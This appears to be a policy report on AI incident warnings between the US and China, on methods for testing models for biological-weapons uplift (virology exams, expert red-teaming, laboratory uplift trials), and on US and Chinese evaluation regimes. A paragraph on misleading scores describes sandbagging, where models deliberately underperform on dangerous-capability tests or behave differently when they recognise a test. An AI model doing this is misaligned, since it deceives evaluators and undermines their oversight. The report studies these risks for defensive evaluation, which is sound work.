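A government that has the facts may still prefer to keep them. A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented:

notify if p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the other government will misread the event as an attack, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that risk that a believed message removes, and c is what the sender loses, in secrets or embarrassment, by disclosing the incident.

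Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a misreading (p = 0.1) that would do 100 units of damage (L = 100). If the message removes half the risk (r = 0.5), it prevents an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 units of damage, so the government should send it if disclosure would do less than 5 units of harm. If the other side mostly disbelieves the message (r = 0.1), it prevents only 1 unit. A government that expects 2 units of harm from disclosure would therefore send the message in the first case but not the second, even though the incident is the same.

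There is some reason to fear that the government receiving a warning would be unlikely to believe it. DefenseScoop (2024) quotes an official on unofficial US-China talks about military AI, in which the participants considered what would happen if one side's AI system destroyed the other's equipment or killed one of its people. The official said that the side harmed would typically assume this was deliberate, and that the side responsible couldn't prove otherwise without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and openness about the technology. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", and it would presumably trouble American planners just as much.

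The two governments therefore have to do most of the work of raising r before an incident. Technicians who have exchanged routine messages for a year know what a normal one looks like and whether the last few were accurate. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before their first AI crisis.

The rule also helps a government decide how much to disclose. A full message might have r = 0.5 and a cost of 2, and a thin one r = 0.3 and a cost of 0.5. If p is 0.1, the full message has the higher net benefit, 3 against 2.5. If p is 0.05, the thin message does, 1 against 0.5. A government should therefore disclose the most detail when the event looks most like an attack, which is also when its security officials will be most reluctant to do so.

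The formula leaves out two benefits of sending a warning. A warning can help the victim stop the damage, which in the hospital case may matter more than any diplomatic effect. It also spares the sender from having to explain a concealment as well as an intrusion if the other side later finds out. But nobody can measure p or r in advance, so an official who wants to keep quiet can always choose a number small enough to justify it.

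### Objections to the channel

The past record suggests that Beijing might not answer. A written notice reduces this problem because it arrives whether or not anyone replies, and Chinese technicians can use the server addresses even if their leaders want to show displeasure. A civilian desk may also be less exposed to political shocks, though IAPS concedes that no US-China channel is immune to them. The Shenzhen summit is mildly encouraging. Although Washington had tightened technology restrictions only days earlier, the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. But both sides badly wanted that meeting, which made it an easy test. In a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing could well stop responding on this channel as well as the others.

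False reassurance may be worse than no message, because the victim might lower its guard too early. A government could blame a deliberate attack on a runaway agent, or it could send an honest message that turns out to be wrong. The receiving desk should therefore treat a notice as a lead to check, and the hospital's defenders should keep working as if it had never come. If one government catches the other lying, it will not believe the next true warning. That risk will deter lies about small matters, but it probably won't deter a government that is about to start a war and needs only one more day of confusion.

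Intelligence officials will worry about what a message gives away. Triolo thinks the channel's durability in tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information. The danger is small in the hospital case, since nearly everything in the notice comes from the developer or is already in the victim's own logs. The danger is high when model weights are stolen, because if Washington warns Beijing that thieves have copied a powerful American model, Chinese agencies might look for a copy themselves. Washington might reasonably wait until it has tried to recover the copies, or tell Beijing only how to recognise attacks made with the model.

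The two governments will sometimes disagree about who was responsible, but they can still use the channel to share facts that both can check, such as when the traffic began and whether it has stopped. If Chinese investigators remain convinced that the hospital attack was deliberate, they can say so through diplomats while their technicians keep asking where else the agent has been. Keeping the two discussions separate would be very hard if patients had died and the public knew.

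The last objection is that AI systems act faster than officials can write to each other. Ruhl himself imagines an incident in which the two countries have only minutes to work together, and The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports similar warnings from experts. In the invented case, the agent did its damage in 20 minutes, well before anybody had used the channel. Only the developer's monitoring or the hospital's defences could have prevented that damage. But the channel could still help prevent retaliation, because officials usually take hours to decide on such a grave step.

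This advantage disappears if either country lets software strike back automatically. A notice that arrives at 12:30 is no use if an automated system retaliated at 09:21. The Jerusalem Post lists both a hotline and a requirement for human control over consequential cyberattacks among the experts' proposals, and the hotline depends on that requirement.

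## How an AI model is tested for help with biological weapons

An incident warning may come too late in biology, so developers and governments try to find out before a model's release whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Models now outscore virologists on written questions about laboratory work, but in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with models completed the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. These results can both be right because the two tests measure different abilities.

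The phrase "biohazard synthesis capability" can cover at least five abilities. A model may be able to recall relevant facts, arrange them into a workable plan, or troubleshoot a failed experiment. It may help design something new, such as a protein, usually by running specialised software. It may also enable a person to succeed in a laboratory where they would otherwise have failed. This last ability depends on the person as well as the model, so a model could do well at the first four and still be little use to somebody who can't tell its good advice from bad.

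### From intent to harm

The broad stages of a biological attack are deciding to attempt one, obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work and releasing the result. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* (2026) finds no public evidence that an AI agent has carried out any of these stages on its own. The more immediate worry is that a model could make one or more of them easier for a person.

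A test of one stage can't show how much a model raises an attacker's overall chance of success, because the attacker has to complete every stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has a 1 in 2 chance of making a sound plan and a 1 in 50 chance of carrying it out in the laboratory. The chance of doing both is 1 in 100. Even a model that guaranteed a sound plan would raise that only to 1 in 50. A model that made the laboratory work five times as likely to succeed would raise it to 1 in 20, and a planning test would not detect that help.

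None of the tests measures how many people would attempt a biological attack. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. The few people who want to commit such an attack rarely have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that powerful models will give it to them, and the tests are relevant only to that concern.

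### Question sets

The cheapest test is an exam. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio developed with academic partners. Its 322 questions are mostly about experiments that have gone wrong. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio described the usual question, in which a researcher explains what they have been growing, under what conditions and what they see, and asks for the most likely problem. The questions draw on images and on know-how that colleagues pass on in person, so a web search seldom answers them. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Answers are scored by exact match, so a partly right answer earns no credit.

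| Who took the test | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own fields | 22.1% | TIME, April 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.6% | TIME, April 2025 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 43.8% | TIME, April 2025 |
| Novices helped by models | 28% | Hindustan Times, May 2026 |
| The latest models at that time, alone | 55–61% | Hindustan Times, May 2026 |
| Beam (Reflection) | 52% | *Beam Model Technical Report*, November 2026 |

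The May figures come from Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which reports that the best models match teams of top human virologists. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also covers a related exam on human pathogens. The 13 models it compared scored between 48.3% and 61%, while experts scored 31%. The top five models were within one percentage point of each other.

A high score on these exams is good evidence that a model has the knowledge and can apply it to a well-described problem, but weaker evidence of ability in the laboratory. Virologists who score 22% run experiments for a living, so laboratory work must depend on much that the exam leaves out, such as noticing that something looks wrong, which the question writer has already done.

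Biology exams were most useful when models failed them, because a model that knew less than a biologist was unlikely to teach users anything dangerous, and its developer could stop testing. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, argues that exams no longer provide this reassurance because models now outscore experts on most of them.

### Experts who probe for dangerous answers

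In expert red-teaming, a specialist acts as an attacker and tries to get dangerous help from a model, usually over a long conversation. The specialist then judges whether the answers were accurate, whether they were new to the specialist, and how much they would help a real attacker. This process may not produce a numerical score.

SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes several such exercises. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that one chatbot offered further steps towards an attack, "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". The chatbot's company later added safeguards, which he considered insufficient. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said that some chatbots combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. Google, OpenAI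 and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

Relman's test revealed a kind of help that an exam can't, because an exam covers only the questions its writers thought of. A model that suggests the next step unasked may help most with problems its user hasn't noticed. But his test had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more the chatbot would help someone than a library would. A specialist also brings years of training to the conversation, and a novice might not ask the right follow-up question or recognise the right answer. Outsiders can hardly check the verdict, because publishing the transcript could help an attacker (an information hazard). The companies' reply is just as hard to check, and it doesn't account for the effort a model saves by collecting scattered information in one place.

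### Agents with biological software

Biologists use specialised programs to predict how proteins behave or to design new ones. Running them normally takes expertise, which has been a barrier to misuse. An AI agent that could choose and run the right program would lower that barrier. A RAND report cites an index of more than 1,100 AI-enabled biological tools released since 2019.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in two parts. In the first part, agents with web access were asked which tool suited a given job. Many scored around 80% when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. Every model did worse when it had to work out the kind of tool needed from a realistic scenario.

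In the second part, the agents had to navigate the code of two tools and use them for simple tasks, which the researchers graded against written criteria. Most agents could do the tasks, but not every time, and success depended on which protein they were working on. Many failures were mundane errors in handling data. The researchers also gave the agents increasing amounts of biological detail to imitate users with more knowledge. This did not reliably help, and on one task many models appeared to do worse with the extra detail.

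These results show that agents can take the first steps with such software. Nobody made the resulting designs in a laboratory, so the results don't show whether the designs would work. Lee and colleagues call the exercises toy tasks and conclude that the agents' design abilities need more targeted testing.

Newer tests of ordinary research decisions don't involve weapons, but they indicate how close agents are to replacing a scientist's judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to a point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. They graded each agent's choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next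 one. These figures are rough because the study is a company's own preprint with one attempt per task, and a laboratory's actual choice isn't always the best one. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 related tasks on reading raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that published papers tend to omit.

### Controlled trials with people

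An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the model, so they can attribute a large enough difference between the two groups to the model.

Most trials have taken place entirely on computers. A February 2026 study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). They still scored only 28% on the VCT, about half of what the best models scored alone a few months later. Newer models may explain part of that gap. The rest must have come from how people worked with the models, for instance because they left out important details or overruled correct advice.

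Laboratory trials are much rarer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) counts only short exercises and pilots of ten people or fewer before its own trial. That trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked on five tasks, from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells, that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The product was a common laboratory tool, not a dangerous pathogen.

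The participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

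| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The core tasks showed no evidence of uplift, since a different result for one person would have made the groups equal. On the cell-growing task, the advantage of the group with models was just short of statistically significant among all participants, and was significant among those who attended regularly. That group also succeeded at the task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across all the tasks, and more people in the group with models completed the step in 21 of them.

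So few people finished that the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that a person with access to an AI model would be about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind as a person without it. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success about a quarter less likely or about two and a half times as likely. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a positive trend that did not reach significance.

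Over the summer, participants without models became more confident that a model would have helped them, while those with one became less confident that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

### Why the 2025 trial does not clear later models

The trial could easily have missed a real and worrying effect, because it was too small given how few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

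The models are also old. Participants started with systems such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. METR, which had a researcher among the co-authors, notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The participants were also inexperienced users, with only four hours of training in using models. Of those given access to models, 40% never uploaded an image, although an obvious use would be to ask about a photograph of a failed experiment.

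The trial made the work easier than it would be in real life, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and split the process into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that even the successful participants could set up a laboratory or complete such a project on their own. For the same reason, the 1.4 does not measure how much models raise the risk of an attack.

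In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND. They looked at one task that requires choosing the right materials and method on a computer before any work by hand. Of the 60 people with models who got that far, the original analysis had counted 56 as having chosen the right materials, but many had requested several options, only some of which were right. Their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who had a chance of succeeding by hand, and 12 of them (41%) did.

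About half of the people had already chosen wrongly before they began work at the bench, often after bad advice from a model, so a lack of hands-on skill can't explain all the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so they expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

If all 60 people had started with a correct choice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. It also covers only one task, and better advice on a computer does not establish that people would succeed in a laboratory. Still, the reanalysis makes the original trial much less reassuring, because better models give less wrong advice.

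There are few direct results with 2026 models. Anthropic tested PhD-level biologists on planning tasks for its Mythos Preview system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. Those with access to models averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although graders considered none of the plans fully workable. This is a significant effect on people who already know biology, but the developer ran the trial itself and the trial involved no laboratory work. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model.

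The delay comes mostly from the work involved. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but the trial took four people more than a year, and a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and using the results to check what the quicker tests mean. Even on that schedule, the newest model would usually be released before its trial ended.

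### What makes a score misleading

An exam is saturated when every model does so well that the scores stop being informative, which usually means scores close to 100%. The best model still gets 39% of the questions wrong on the pathogen exam in the Beam report, so that exam isn't saturated in the usual sense. But all 13 models score far above the experts, and the leaders' scores are almost equal. The exam therefore can no longer rule out concern about any of them or show which of the top five deserves more. Harder questions would separate the models again, but they wouldn't provide the reassurance that a below-expert score once did, because there is no obvious human standard above "better than the experts".

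A model's score also depends on the form of the question. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to an earlier set of biology research tasks, has more realistic questions, so a model often has to write its own answer and find information in files or databases. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the earlier version, depending on the model. Anyone who judged the models' usefulness in research by the earlier scores would have overestimated all of them.

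Weak elicitation makes a test understate a model's ability. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through better prompts, extra tools or further training. In the experiment by Reilly and colleagues, a one-sentence hint showed that agents often had knowledge they had failed to use. If a tester asks only once, a failure may reflect the wording of the question more than the model's ability. An attacker with months available would keep trying, and other people may meanwhile build tools that make the model more useful. But elicitation can also be overdone, if the tester's hint contains the part that a real user wouldn't know.

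Refusals cause a similar problem. In the RAND study, models with private weights often declined to answer or triggered a content filter, particularly on questions that involved some risk. If testers count a refusal as a wrong answer, a capable model with strict safeguards looks the same as an ignorant one. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief can remove the safeguards. Testers therefore need to test the model both as the public will use it and without its safeguards. Unless the model is open-weight, the second test requires the developer's cooperation.

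A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. Van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, which researchers call sandbagging. This doesn't mean that released models do it, but exams are easy to recognise because they have numbered options and an unusual number of questions on alarming topics. Testers can make their questions look more like ordinary work, or compare the suspect score with the model's results on harmless biology of similar difficulty. They would need to explain, for example, why a model is good at troubleshooting experiments on plant cells but bad at troubleshooting those on animal viruses.

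Models can also score too high if, for example, the questions have leaked onto the internet and into their training data. Reilly and colleagues built their tasks from private laboratory records to avoid this. Keeping questions secret makes the scores more reliable, but outsiders then have to trust whoever wrote the questions.

### Whether hands-on skill is still the limit

The remaining argument is about tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Many biologists see the need for it as the main protection against amateur attackers. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. Knowing why an experiment failed, and what to change next time, is a skill that people can't learn from a textbook alone. Joe Torres, a senior author of the 2025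 trial, adds that the models often produced "answers that looked plausible but were wrong", which novices are the least able to notice.

Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this view lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while following a procedure in the right order and recognising common failures take weeks to months. In their estimate, only diagnosing new kinds of failure and exercising expert judgement take years, and they believe the simplest routes to harm don't require these skills. They point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter an international engineering biology competition every year.

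The 2025 trial partly supports both sides. Growing cells was thought to require hands-on experience, yet more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. Jia and colleagues seem to be right that novices can pick up some basic techniques quickly. But after eight weeks in a well-stocked laboratory, only about 6% of all participants had completed the three core tasks, so getting a whole sequence to work is much harder than learning each technique. The student competition is weaker evidence than it looks, because its teams usually have teachers and an attacker working alone would not. The two sides disagree about whether a model could take the teacher's place.

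The disagreement is therefore about which skills the easiest harmful route requires. If basic technique is enough, a model that gives correct advice removes many of a novice's remaining obstacles. If the route also requires expert judgement, the model must supply that too, based on what the user can describe or photograph. Neither side can prove its case in public, because a convincing demonstration would have to reveal the route.

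In arguing that uplift should be taken seriously, Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that getting everything in one answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues supports him, since participants who had the internet but no model did far worse. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other controlled studies found little evidence that models add much to what people can already do with the internet. His argument is weaker still for laboratory work, where the internet group in the 2025 trial did about as well on the core tasks as the group with models.

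The focus on novices may be a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic's planning trial also suggests this, though it tested only written plans. People with training also have less to learn, so a smaller uplift could make them dangerous. METR wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now, but these will be considerably harder to run than the 2025 trial with novices. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new work than for an existing procedure. The work skilled participants attempt could also be hazardous, so the organisers would need much stricter oversight than they did for undergraduates learning to grow cells.

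## How the United States and China each run such tests

A small American government office tests unreleased models for biological risk, but only with the companies' consent. Chinese law requires an assessment before a chatbot opens to the public, and the regulator can block its release, but the assessment mainly covers forbidden content. Research institutes run the Chinese tests that most resemble the American ones, but they have no power over developers.

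### What CAISI can and can't do

CAISI started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its core work is evaluating frontier models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and has since renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta is not among the five companies.

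The agreements cover tests both before and after a model's release. Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened or missing safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not say how many dealt with biology.

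No one is required to act on a bad result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that both the companies and the rest of the federal government are free to ignore CAISI. Congress has not written the centre into law, though a bill that a House committee took up in June would do so.

CAISI is also short of money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A laboratory trial like the one with novices in 2025 would cost almost a fifth of that. Transformer reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some and kept them private, but outsiders can't tell.

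They have had even less information since the pause on publishing in June 2026. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, ordered the pause while the government carried out a new executive order, and that internal testing continued. CAISI and the British institute still published a joint assessment of a Chinese model in July, but by November ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring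 the centre more money and attention.

### A federal review for hacking only

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs security agencies and the Treasury to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

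The order doesn't mention biology, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would never become a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements, but the officials with the most influence over the new process would have no formal reason to look at it.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. A month later, the White House still had not published it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, though.

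The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary process could miss risks if major developers stay out, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both writes the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that the outside assessors be federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers.

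The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September also agreed to work with independent auditors. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is different from testing how much a model could help someone make a weapon.

The American government can nonetheless stop a release. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive questions on hacking and biology. Three days later, according to Brookings, the government issued an export-control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American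 users.

CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on this decision. Transformer reports that the centre apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision among themselves. The Congressional Research Service connects the episode with advanced cyber capabilities, so the episode doesn't show how Washington would respond to a biological result. Developers can't know in advance which test score would lead to an order, because the government has not published a threshold.

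### The companies' own thresholds

American AI companies set their own thresholds for biology. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and requires stronger safeguards before such a model is released. A "Critical" model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without people, and it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model could help a novice that much.

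Anthropic also has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In September 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2.

The two companies' lower thresholds look similar, but they aren't interchangeable, because each company chooses its own tests and judges its own results. A model that OpenAI rated High might fall just short of CB-1 if Anthropic tested it, or the other way round.

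The company still releases a model that reaches the lower threshold to the public, but with protections such as filters on dangerous questions and monitoring of users. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and the attempts may have been innocent, but it gives some support to the view that testers should study people with scientific training as well as beginners.

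California's SB 53 makes these promises partly binding. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. Each company chooses its own thresholds and tests, so a developer can break the law by ignoring its own threshold but is unlikely to break it by setting that threshold too high.

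### China's assessment before launch

In China the basic duty is national and compulsory. Under Article 17 of the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This normally includes public chatbots. The CAC oversees these pre-deployment assessments, according to Logogram, and can block a service from opening to the Chinese public if it hasn't been through one.

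The assessment measures something different from CAISI's tests. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the details in its 2024 technical document *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, mostly to do with content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider must have at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The document mentions biological weapons only in a general reminder to watch for long-term risks.

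This assessment scores whether a model refuses the dangerous questions in the set, so a model that could guide a novice through difficult laboratory work would pass if it refused them all, and a model with no knowledge of biology would fail if it tried to answer them.

Refusals are still worth measuring when a chatbot runs on a company's own servers, because users can't easily remove them. They protect much less once people can download a model and retrain it. Brookings notes that almost all Chinese models are open source, so China's compulsory test concentrates on a safeguard that many users of those models could remove.

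Article 2 of the 2023 measures also exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The measures would not cover a laboratory that only used a model internally, and they might not cover a company that published a model's weights solely for foreign users. However, most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot in China, so the regulator can still put pressure on them.

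### Chinese work on biological risk

Chinese officials recognise the biological threat in a non-binding document. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese experts drew up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and published in September 2025, lists the danger that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommends precautions to developers but does not set a biological test that they have to pass.

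Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Under this framework, risk depends on where people will use a model, who might misuse it, and which abilities it would give them. The same biological knowledge could therefore be a greater risk in a downloadable model than in one that only a few approved hospitals can use.

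The framework then sets a yellow line and a red line for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. These lines are the closest Chinese equivalent to the American companies' thresholds, and they are also voluntary.

The same month, Shanghai AI Lab applied the framework to recent models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven kinds of risk, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication, and reports that no model crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line, and they wanted more detailed threat modelling before making a firmer claim. OpenAI reached much the same position that month, when it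 applied stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that a model could seriously help novices.

Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models itself, so it is not a disinterested judge. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, with researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has also presented a framework for evaluating frontier risks, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). More than one Chinese institution could therefore take part in a technical comparison with CAISI.

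Shanghai AI Laboratory also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which was launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. The association can represent Chinese researchers at international meetings and help them agree on methods, but the developer or the CAC would decide whether to act on a worrying result from one of its members.

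### Published results and what they can tell us

Some published tests measure weapons-relevant knowledge, while others are general science exams. CAISI's published reports on two Chinese models use general science exams. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) includes GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) adds FrontierScience, an OpenAI test with olympiad problems and doctoral-level research questions in the same three subjects. Neither report includes a test of whether the model can help with biological weapons.

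| Evaluator and date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, April 2025 | Virology Capabilities Test | o3: 43.8%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 37.6% |
| Shanghai AI Lab, July 2025 | Biological and chemical risks, one of seven areas | No red line crossed; most models possibly past the yellow line |
| CAISI, December 2025 | GPQA (general science) | Kimi K2 Thinking: 83.8%; DeepSeek V3.1: 79.3%; GPT-5: 86.9%; Claude Opus 4: 78.8% |
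| CAISI, May 2026 | FrontierScience (general science) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 74%; GPT-5.5: 79%; Claude Opus 4.6: 72% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Planning tasks for PhD-level biologists (Mythos Preview) | 0.64 with models; 0.37 with only the internet |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Its own thresholds | Claude Opus 5.5: CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached |
| Reflection, November 2026 | Virology Capabilities Test | Beam: 52% |

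CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the leading American models, but that figure averages five fields, and the FrontierScience scores deserve more attention. The model scored an estimated 32% on a hacking test, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, but on FrontierScience it was only five points behind GPT-5.5 and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Its lag in biology may therefore be much shorter than eight months. FrontierScience doesn't prove this, because it combines three subjects and doesn't test anything about weapons. Still, anyone relying on the overall lag as a safety margin in biology should want a direct test first.

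DeepSeek's own results made the model look about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's estimate differed by six months, and much of that difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI had fixed its list in advance and included private questions that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for. When CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA-Diamond, it got the same result.

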